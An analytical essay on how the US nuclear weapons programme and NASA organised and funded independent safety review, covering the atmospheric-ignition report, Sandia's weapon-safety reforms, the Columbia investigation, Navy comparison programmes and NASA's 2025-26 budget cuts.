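The American government both funded and judged the safety testing of its nuclear weapons, which it built in the belief that the country's survival could depend on them. If high stakes alone make a state careful, the effect should be visible here. The programme produced some very rigorous safety work, but it also kept weapons with known weaknesses on alert for about 18 years after its engineers had worked out how to fix them.

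### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, went to see Arthur Compton, the physicist he reported to. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton later recalled Oppenheimer's fear that the heat of the explosion might make hydrogen in seawater or nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might then spread around the planet.

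Physicists on the project calculated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The best-known written version of the argument came a year later in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is largely transparent to it. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched and that the energy would stay where the reaction produced it.

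Even on these assumptions, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The physicists calculated that heating a sphere 57 metres in radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the first bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

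The report's abstract, as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that a further energy loss, from electrons to light, would prevent a chain reaction even with much larger bombs. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, which quotes less of the abstract, takes it to mean that such bombs might still be dangerous.

A margin of 1.6 is reassuring only if the calculation left nothing out. In March 1954 the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected, because they had treated part of the fuel as inert. The ignition estimate was more cautious, since it assumed a very high reaction rate. Even so, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk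 had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he seems never to have corrected her account. LA-602 contains no such probability. It compares energy gained with energy lost, and nobody has shown how that comparison could yield a figure of three in a million.

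Before the Trinity test, apparently only physicists on the project reviewed the risk that the bomb would set off a self-sustaining nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, published an explanation for the public in March 1946. That same month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, warned that the case for taking even a slight risk of this kind looked very weak to an outsider. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory published a fuller analysis and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances.

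Secrecy ruled out outside review before the first test, but the people checking its safety would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong. By contrast, an accident with a single bomb might kill a bomber crew or a town while the officials who could have prevented it survived.

### One-point safety

Crews could make the earliest bombs safe by keeping the nuclear core apart from the explosives until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the laboratories moved to sealed weapons that contain both, which are quicker to use and easier to maintain. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains in the history *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that switches and other components then had to provide the safety that separation had provided.

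The conventional explosives in such a weapon must go off at several points almost at once to cause a nuclear explosion. In a fire or crash, they are more likely to go off at just one. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at one point would almost certainly produce no significant nuclear yield. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995) describes the standard as less than a one in a million chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT, which the design must meet without help from any mechanical safety device.

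From late 1955 the laboratories tested designs at the Nevada test site by setting off the explosives at a single point. Some designs failed. In July 1957 the Pascal-A test yielded about 55 tons of TNT, when its designers had expected a pound or two, and in December Coulomb-C yielded about 500 tons. These severe tests exposed faults in the laboratories' own work. The limit still varied from weapon to weapon. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who later campaigned for safer weapons, described the one-point requirements of the next ten years as "dealer's choice".

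### One in a million of what?

One-point safety does not help if an accident sends a proper firing signal to all the detonators. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. On one of them the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. In a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that a single low-voltage switch, still set to safe, had prevented a nuclear explosion. Jones added that short circuits and human error had turned such switches on during other flights.

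Officials told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was practically impossible, but their own studies were less reassuring. One study assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended limiting the chance of one to 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Another put the chance at 1 in 10 million over the life of a weapon in storage, but its figures for weapons loaded on aircraft implied a 1 in 5 chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade.

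By the mid-1960s a typical requirement for a new weapon was that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts how Carl Walske, chairman of the committee through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the requirement did not specify whether the limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. If it applied per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have about a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers told Walske they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

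The accident record could not confirm a probability that small. The United States has had 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents and no accidental nuclear explosion. Even if every accident had been a valid test of whether the weapon would detonate, that record would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a probability above about 9 per cent per accident. Many were not valid tests, because the weapon had no core installed.

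Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 replaced the vague requirement with two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million per weapon per accident in an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash. A stockpile of 10,000 weapons that just met the first limit would have about a one in 100,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions. Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standard to add to the time or cost of developing weapons, which suggests that officials thought existing practice was close to good enough.

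### The group that burned circuit boards

Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, including its safety devices, and its managers had not been eager to hear criticism of those devices. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore site, wrote a paper calling for reforms in safety design. A senior manager had it withdrawn and told Brumleve to give specific cases. Managers found the evidence in the rewritten version too thin, and Brumleve's department head, Peurifoy, declined to approve publication.

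Two accidents changed attitudes to nuclear weapon safety. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. In both accidents, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. About a month after the Thule crash, Jack Howard, Sandia's vice-president for weapon development, called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was the laboratory's first.

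Howard then approved a safety department with Stevens as its head. As Stevens remembers the deal, about six engineers had two years to find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, or the department would close. The new limits created the need for the department, but the initiative came from inside the laboratory, and neither Walske nor the agency that funded Sandia had asked for a separate group.

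One of the group's first studies showed that calculation would not be enough. To avoid secrecy rules, the engineers modelled an imaginary electric stove whose switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon, and ran the model on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. Even this simple system had far too many ways to fail to examine one by one. Stevens already distrusted contractors' estimates that put the risk below one in 10 billion, because nobody had the data to support them.

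A division under Stan Spray began burning, crushing and overheating components to see how they behaved. Designers had assumed that heat would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, and that a short circuit would make a weapon fail safely. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says these assumptions had no technical basis. The tests showed that the plastic around a circuit board could char and begin to conduct electricity, and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit, so engineers could no longer rely on a wiring diagram to predict how a weapon would behave in a fire.

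One damaged board came from a warhead that had just gone into production. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the units already delivered, and the laboratory added fuses to correct the fault. The bad test result stopped production, though only a handful of weapons had been made and none had reached forces in the field.

Spray's group reported to senior management, not to weapon project managers, but it could not approve or reject designs. Stevens wanted it that way so that responsibility for safety stayed with each project's engineers and their superiors. Spray later said that having no authority helped, because designers listened more readily to an independent colleague than they would have to an inspector.

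### Why testing could not prove safety

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails no more than once in a million accidents, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure, each of which would destroy a device. Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that this would use up far more parts than the laboratories would ever make for weapons. Donnell adds that Sandia lacks facilities to reproduce some of the worst conditions, and that no number of tests could cover every combination of fire, impact and stray electricity. The conclusion is that "it is impossible to test-in safety", so engineers must design it in.

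By 1972 Sandia had worked out a safety approach that relies on simple physical behaviour. A barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that detonate the weapon. Switches in the barrier let current through only when they receive a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If a fire grows hot enough to threaten the barrier, an essential part of the weapon fails before the barrier does.

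Designers can also use two independent safety devices and test each one separately. If each fails at most once in 1,000 accidents, both should fail together at most once in a million. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the one-in-1,000 figure for a device, and running that many is expensive but possible.

However, the multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently. If 1 per cent of each device's failures came from a cause that defeats both, such as an unusually hot fire, both would fail in about one accident in 100,000. That is ten times the limit, and testing each device alone would not reveal the shared cause. Whether the devices are independent is a judgement about physics and design, so someone with the right expertise has to challenge it. Donnell describes reviews by colleagues and by assessors from inside and outside the design organisation.

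### New weapons and old ones

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports, many of which were new to him, and later said they "scared the hell out of me". He required the new safety features in every new design, and could enforce this because no new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile without his approval. Weapons with the features began to enter service in about 1977.

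Peurifoy had no such power over weapons that the armed services already held. In 1974 he and his vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about their concerns and recommended modifying or retiring several older types. The last of these stayed on alert until 1990. The same government had paid for the old and new weapons and the same laboratory had designed their safety devices, so the main difference was whether an objecting engineer could withhold a signature.

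The division of roles made the laboratories reluctant to criticise the military. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Energy Department, funded Sandia. The armed services set the requirements for each weapon and took custody of it, but the civilian agency paid most of the cost. Peurifoy called the military "a customer who had no budget responsibility". The laboratories needed that customer to keep ordering weapons.

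Some of the first resistance came from inside Sandia. When Peurifoy and Fowler briefed other managers in February 1974, opponents argued that recommending changes would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that newer weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the changes would take money from research. A private firm that had to recall its own product could face similar objections. Officials in Washington were no more receptive. Don Cotter, the former Sandia manager who had withdrawn Brumleve's paper, asked, "Who do you guys think you are?"

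The military also had a reasonable argument against adding safety devices, because each one is another part that can fail when the President orders the weapon's use. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in a Navy missile warhead was so unreliable that the Navy lost almost all confidence in the weapon, and the laboratory had to replace every warhead. The Army had objected to an extra switch on its missile warheads out of the same concern about reliability.

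Cost is a weaker explanation. Peurifoy estimated that modifying a weapon cost about $100,000. At that price, modifying the roughly 1,000 short-range missiles that bombers still carried on alert in 1988 would have cost about $100 million, around 1 per cent of what the Air Force had planned in 1979 to spend on equipping B-52s with new cruise missiles. According to Peurifoy's notes, the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. Work on the Mark 28, one of its most common bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

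Stevens, Spray and others showed the burned circuit boards at many briefings, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen them. Two accidents in one week of September 1980 showed that the danger remained. A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and only the direction of the wind kept the flames from the missiles. Days later a missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing its warhead clear of the complex.

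Dissent had worked better where the rules provided for it. In joint safety studies of complete weapon systems, the Atomic Energy Commission had a vote alongside the armed services, and the report had to include minority opinions. Stevens counts about 50 such opinions between 1960 and 1975, more than 90 per cent of them from the commission's member, the only civilian with a vote. In the early 1970s the commission's member, Dick Shay, argued that a knowledgeable crewman could tamper with the launch circuits of the Polaris submarine missile. The military members withdrew their support once the Navy had proposed some changes, but Shay maintained his objection. A demonstration proved him right, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

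Shay received a pay rise in 1974, partly for this work, while Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989. Shay had a vote and could formally record an objection, whereas Peurifoy was asking the owners of a weapon to reopen a matter they considered closed.

### The Moe and Drell panels

In 1988 the Energy Department reviewed how it managed weapon safety, and Peurifoy helped choose the chairman, Gordon Moe. Moe had started as a Sandia engineer and had worked at the White House, but he was by then a private consultant, so neither the laboratories nor the military could easily punish him. His panel's main example was the short-range attack missile, whose warhead had been on Fowler's list since 1974. The panel reported that attention to safety had waned. Moe briefed officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, but little happened in response.

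The breakthrough came after Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989 and heard a half-hour briefing from Peurifoy. Glenn raised the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not known about it. Moe then briefed Watkins, who took it to the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Energy Department officials also tried to mention the missile's problems in a routine safety report to the President, but the Defense Department delayed the report for more than three months. The secretaries must now forward the laboratory heads' reports unchanged, which makes that kind of obstruction harder.

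The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to investigate, and in May 1990 the *Washington Post* published a series of articles on the weapons. Cheney took the missiles off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December. That month the Drell panel reported that serious problems had gone unattended for at least ten years. Using more detailed calculations than earlier reviewers had, the panel also found that some warheads were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion than the laboratories had believed. It recommended the modern electrical safety features for the whole stockpile, along with explosives that are much harder to set off and cores that resist fire.

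Mello, writing for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, agrees that the electrical problem was serious but is suspicious of the rest. Putting the new explosives and cores into every weapon would have meant dozens of nuclear tests and tens of billions of dollars of work for the laboratories, just as the end of the Cold War was reducing demand for new designs. A laboratory whose income depends on new weapons has a motive to play down faults in old ones, but when orders fall, finding faults brings in work. Mello also disputes the Livermore director's claim that the Grand Forks fire could have been worse than the Chernobyl reactor accident, and says such claims are at least a hundred times too high for an accident that scatters plutonium.

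The armed services did not make all the proposed changes. In 1993 John Deutch, then a senior defense official, told Congress that giving one type of submarine warhead the less sensitive explosive would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. Cheaper measures removed much of the risk. The Navy stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with their warheads attached. The Air Force had ended its airborne alert flights the day after the Thule crash in 1968, and in 1991 President Bush took the remaining bombers off alert. About 84 per cent of serious accidents had involved aircraft, so keeping bombs off aircraft in peacetime reduced the risk more than most design changes would have.

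### People outside the programme

The government tested hardest for an accidental explosion, which would have threatened national defence. The programme protected its neighbours and workers much less well than it protected the country from such an explosion. Fallout from Castle Bravo reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers in the United States. Congress voted compensation for some victims of fallout in 1990 and for sick weapons workers in 2000. According to Mello, accidents, chemicals and radiation killed many workers in the weapons plants, while no finished nuclear weapon is known to have injured anyone in an accident, except possibly clean-up crews.

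### Assessment without nuclear explosions

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. In October 2025 President Trump called for tests to resume, and days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Assessment now combines records of past tests with computer models, experiments on components and inspections of weapons taken from the stockpile. Engineers identify the parts that matter most for safety and apply stricter controls to their design and manufacture. They also destroy some samples in tests during the weapon's service life. Red teams from the other laboratories challenge the work. The laboratory heads must say in their annual reports whether they need an explosive test to resolve a problem.

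The loss of explosive testing matters less for the safety of existing weapons than for certifying changes to them. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who advised Congress, found that ageing usually makes a weapon less reliable, not more dangerous. Electrical safety never depended on nuclear explosions, because Spray's group could test components in a laboratory, for example by burning a circuit board. A new explosive or core would be harder to certify without nuclear tests. In 1994 Drell and Peurifoy, who had both pressed for safer weapons, advised against altering the nuclear components without being able to test the result.

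The main weakness of the present system is that all the reviewers belong to one small community. The Energy Department pays both the laboratory that designs a weapon and the one that criticises it, and both work in secret. Rivalry between laboratories gives reviewers a reason to look for faults, but they may share assumptions, as the designers did about solder.

### Missing records

Much of this account comes from Stevens's history, which also has a classified version with more detail and the outcomes of disputes that the public one leaves out. Stevens ran the safety department and wrote partly from memory. Donnell, Weaver and Wolfgang all worked at Sandia too, so the public record covers the engineers' side more fully than that of the officers who turned them down. The military may have had good technical reasons, still secret, for refusing some changes.

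Even the people responsible for safety did not have the full record at the time. Peurifoy said he had no access to reports of many accidents before he became a director. The official list of 32 covers only serious accidents, and by one count more than 1,000 weapons were involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. The reports that might help settle Sagan's dispute with his critics over luck and good defences are the ones most likely to be secret, because they would describe how close each weapon came to detonating.

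## Spacecraft and submarines: one treasury, different results

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. To find out why NASA had missed the danger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the shuttle programme with three federal programmes that ran hazardous machinery and had mostly avoided disaster (*Report Volume I*, 2003). One keeps the Navy's submarines watertight, another runs the Navy's reactors, and the third checks Air Force rockets before launch. American taxpayers paid for all four, so the comparison keeps the source of funding the same while the internal organisation varies.

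### Safety offices that lived on programme money

NASA had tried several times to set up separate safety staff. In the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme paid for a reliability and quality office, which had disappeared by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to create separate safety offices. Congress also set up an outside advisory group, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The new offices still drew their money from the programmes they oversaw.

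The shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in 1986. A presidential commission under William Rogers then called for a safety chief with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the post a month later, but made its holder responsible for policy, without direct authority over safety work.

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres were not fully independent because they "obtained most of their funds from activities" they were supposed to oversee. The auditors recommended central funding, and reported that most of NASA's safety managers believed it would make them independent. NASA did not adopt the recommendation, and the old arrangement was still in place when Columbia made its last flight in 2003.

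In practice, a programme manager bought safety services from a centre's safety office, and a programme with less money bought fewer of them. This was close to the auditing of Gujarat's factories, where the client paid the auditor, except that here both worked for the government. The Columbia board wrote that the programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety roles at once, for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, that official gave headquarters a supposedly independent review of work they had managed.

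In 1996 NASA began to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and cut back its own inspections. Major General John Barry, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told an October 2003 hearing on nuclear safety that required government inspections had fallen from more than 40,000 to 8,500, according to the transcript published by the Department of Energy. Barry would not say what the right number was, because some of the old checks had been useless. For example, photographers used to film the underside of each shuttle at the Kennedy Space Center for debris thrown up from a dry lake bed, although shuttles landed there on a hard runway.

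The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996 and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team found that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's control of risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's design rules did not allow any foam from the fuel tank to hit the heat shield, according to the briefing notes in the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003). Foam hit it repeatedly over 22 years, but the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. NASA's problem database included only strikes that someone had declared an "in-flight anomaly", so anyone who searched it would have underestimated how often foam came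 off.

A waiver allowed the shuttle to keep flying while it broke a technical rule. By 2003 the programme was tracking 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The shuttle programme controlled the budget, the schedule, the technical rules and the waivers. A waiver required almost none of the money and time that the programme would have spent on a redesign.

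Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off and struck one of the booster rockets. Managers cleared the next flight by restating earlier arguments that foam was harmless. That flight landed safely, and nobody raised the strike at the readiness review for Columbia.

*Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) recounts that foam hit Columbia 81.7 seconds after launch. A team of engineers asked for in-orbit pictures of the damaged area, but programme managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without that evidence. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. The Boeing analysts who ran it in Houston had only recently taken over the work, and nobody consulted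 the more experienced team in California. The engineers' 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting.

Safety staff attended these meetings and said very little. The board blamed their silence on a lack of money and engineering capacity independent of the shuttle programme. It did not show that any safety officer kept quiet to protect a budget, and it described the influence of cost and schedule as easy and unintentional. Engineers outside the safety offices also worried about the foam, but kept their concerns to e-mails among colleagues because of distance and rank. Besides better funding, the safety offices needed engineers who could run their own tests, as the board later did on the wing panels, and the authority to insist that the tests be done.

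Schedule pressure made this worse, as theory predicts. NASA was trying to meet a launch date for a section of the International Space Station with shrinking resources.

### Submarines that may not dive until someone certifies them

Two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until an independent body had recertified it, so a commander who wanted full use of the ship had a reason to get the checks done. SUBSAFE required a submarine's managers to prove that it was safe, whereas during Columbia's last flight the engineers had to prove that there was a danger.

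SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from the office that owns the technical rules and from a separate organisation that checks compliance. At the 2003 hearing, a nuclear safety official named Mansfield said this means fleet commanders sometimes cannot have their ships where and when they want them, because the engineers insist on a repair first. The board also found that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas a shuttle manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule.

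The submarine USS Scorpion sank in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began. The Navy had not yet certified it under the programme, so its loss is weak evidence about whether certification works.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the government office responsible for the nuclear propulsion of American warships, from research and design to disposal. The fleet runs the reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The office's director serves for at least eight years, long enough to face the results of most decisions. The office also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax one can find out why it exists.

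Contractors send recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed documents, and the office expects contractors to reach a view without guidance from headquarters. Leaders also ask for minority opinions. If nobody disagrees, management has to examine the proposal critically itself. NASA had an anonymous reporting system for safety concerns, but the board's interviews suggested that dissent rarely reached the top.

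Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. NASA had not used any of its own accidents in this way to train new engineers or future managers.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and the managers who must deliver ships on time and within budget cannot waive those requirements. The board thought this separation was crucial. Naval Reactors is still far from independent in the ordinary sense, since the same office designs reactors, oversees their construction and judges their safety.

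By 2003 American warships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an accident rate above about one in 1,800 reactor-years. The shuttle had lost two vehicles in 113 flights, or one in 57. The two figures measure different hazards. Warship reactors are developed from a design the Navy has used for decades, while each shuttle launch pushed a partly experimental machine close to its limits. The reactor record also leaves out the loss of two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion, which sank without a known reactor accident.

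### Are the rocket failure rates a fair comparison?

The government set up the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, in 1960. Its roughly 2,200 technical staff follow each Air Force launch from the design requirements to a review after the flight. Before launch, the corporation sends the Air Force a formal letter stating that it has independently verified that the vehicle is ready. The board said the corporation faced no schedule or cost pressure.

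The board said this work had "significantly reduced engineering errors". Expendable rockets, which fly only once, failed in 2.9 per cent of launches with Aerospace's involvement, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. If independent checking accounted for the whole difference, its effect would be one of the largest on record for a safety review.

The evidence is too thin for that. The figures come from a briefing at a forum that the Aerospace Corporation itself hosted in September 2002, and the board gave neither the number of launches nor the years. Two failures in 69 launches would give 2.9 per cent, and six in 41 would give 14.6 per cent. If the samples were that small, one more failure would raise the Air Force rate from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent.

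The two groups of launches probably differed in other ways too. New rockets fail more often than established ones, so a commercial sector with more new designs would have a higher failure rate regardless of who checked them. The Air Force was also launching satellites it could not easily replace, and could afford to spend more on getting them into orbit. A commercial customer can insure the satellite and accept a higher risk in return for a cheaper launch. The board did not adjust for these differences.

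As a counter-example, Mansfield said that NASA's own programme for launching uncrewed rockets had an even better record than the Air Force's, although he gave no figure. NASA engineers who were independent of the rocket makers oversaw the launches. The programme had no secure budget for these engineers, so it borrowed them from the science centres, mainly the Goddard Space Flight Center, and hid the arrangement from budget-cutters. Many came from the teams whose satellites were on board, so a failed launch could destroy their own work. If Mansfield was right, outside verification is not the only way to achieve a low failure rate, and checkers without central funding can still be effective if they answer to the people who would bear the loss.

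The shuttle's loss rate of 1.8 per cent was lower than the 2.9 per cent for the Air Force rockets. This does not show that the shuttle had the better safety organisation, because a vehicle that carries people has larger safety margins and costs far more to build.

### The technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle, which would be responsible for safety requirements and alone could waive them. It would also keep hazard records, study how risks change over time, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counts as an anomaly. With that last power, it could have stopped managers from relabelling foam strikes as routine maintenance. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately recommended that the headquarters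 safety office have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

At the 2003 hearing Eggenberger, another nuclear safety official, objected that engineers in the main programme might pass every hard question to the new office and stop thinking about safety themselves. Someone at the top also has to be able to say yes or no, or nobody is in charge. Sandia's safety group had gone without approval powers for the same reason. Barry replied that the programme manager would still be responsible for daily operations, and that few decisions would need a waiver. When one did, the office would insist on real analysis, which NASA had too often replaced with slides. Barry did not expect quick results, and the board allowed NASA to resume flights before the new office was in place.

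NASA accepted the board's report in full, but its first plan, published in September 2003, contained almost nothing about the technical authority. The House committee warned in its briefing notes that NASA had a poor record of carrying out recommendations about its organisation. In July, before the report came out, NASA had set up a safety centre at its Langley site and described it as consistent with the board's thinking. It dropped that description after the board publicly disagreed. NASA also planned to have the shuttle programme review its own waivers.

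After Challenger, a team from the National Academy of Sciences had the power to reject NASA's repairs, and turned down the agency's first two designs for the faulty booster joint. The Academy offered a similar review after Columbia, but NASA apparently declined. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, did not want anyone outside the agency to approve a return to flight, because that might blur the responsibility of its own managers.

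NASA later made technical authority a permanent part of its organisation. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff have their own chain of command and can take a disagreement with a programme manager as far as the administrator. According to the panel's website, Congress also told the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year on how well NASA was following the board's recommendations.

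### An independent budget that is easy to cut

The technical authority now has its own line in NASA's budget, so programme managers can no longer shrink it by buying less of its time. The White House can still propose to cut it. In May 2025 NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) set out these requests:

| Budget, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
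| NASA as a whole | 24,877.0 | 18,809.1 | −24% |
| Engineering, safety and operations | 1,088.3 | 620.3 | −43% |
| Agency technical authority | 196.1 | 69.6 | −65% |

The proposed cut to the technical authority was more than two and a half times as deep as the cut to the agency. The same supplement included large planned cuts to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs independent tests for programmes across the agency, and to the programme in which a second team checks critical software. Central funding protects checkers from the managers they check, but it also makes their whole budget depend on one source.

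In July 2025 a group of NASA employees published a formal dissent, reproduced in the forum thread *White House may seek to slash NASA’s science budget by 50 percent*. They opposed changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and said NASA was moving away from the lessons of Columbia. In response to a separate complaint about the cuts, NASA said it "will never compromise on safety" and would follow the budget Congress passed, according to Spaceflight Now's *Report argues NASA is illegally using President’s Budget Request*.

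Congress rejected most of the proposed overall cut. The law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 gave NASA $24.4 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025* (2025). But many staff had already left. The Government Accountability Office's *NASA* (2026), an assessment of the agency's major projects, found that NASA had lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of the total, and that 25 of 36 projects had reported effects. House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026) accused NASA of carrying out the proposed cuts before Congress had decided on them. Their report is partisan, but the loss of staff is not in dispute. NASA said in February 2026 that it would start hiring again.

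In its 2025 annual report, released that same month, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel feared that departures, budget uncertainty and changes of leadership would weaken NASA's oversight of its commercial partners, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel also concluded that budget cuts had pushed the International Space Station to "the brink of safe operations".

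A 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule showed that NASA still had trouble admitting that something had gone wrong. The capsule, with astronauts on board, lost five thrusters and some of its control near the space station, but NASA declared neither a mishap nor a close call. The panel found that this confused staff about who owned the risk and made it harder for the agency to learn. In February 2026 NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency had a technical authority throughout, but the authority did not settle the question the Columbia board had wanted such an office to decide.

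The panel put much of the blame on contracts. NASA bought Starliner flights as a service at a fixed price, which the panel found had made it harder for the agency to assert its responsibility for the crew. A March 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general found a related problem with the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building to put astronauts on the Moon. The audit concluded that the contracts had controlled costs well, with SpaceX's up 6 per cent and Blue Origin's up less than 1 per cent, but found gaps in the oversight of crew safety, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*.

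The panel cannot stop a launch, but its advice sometimes changes NASA's plans. After it concluded that the Artemis III mission could not land people on the Moon with an adequate margin of safety, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed the flight to a rehearsal in Earth orbit. In October 2026 the panel turned to Artemis IV, which is now due to make the landing in 2028, as Marcia Smith reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Here a government in a race has again chosen to test less than its advisers want. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test, and the lander does not have to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China does.

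### Chosen because they did well

The Columbia board picked SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation because they had largely avoided accidents, and looked for what they had in common. It also began with a list of traits from high-reliability theory and normal accident theory, so it was likely to notice those traits. To learn whether a separate technical authority prevents accidents, the board would also have needed to study organisations that had one and failed, and others that did well without one. With only a few cases, it could not separate the effect of the authority from the effects of long-serving leaders, mature designs or generous budgets.

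The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing another crew, but that is too few flights to show whether it had become safer. If the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

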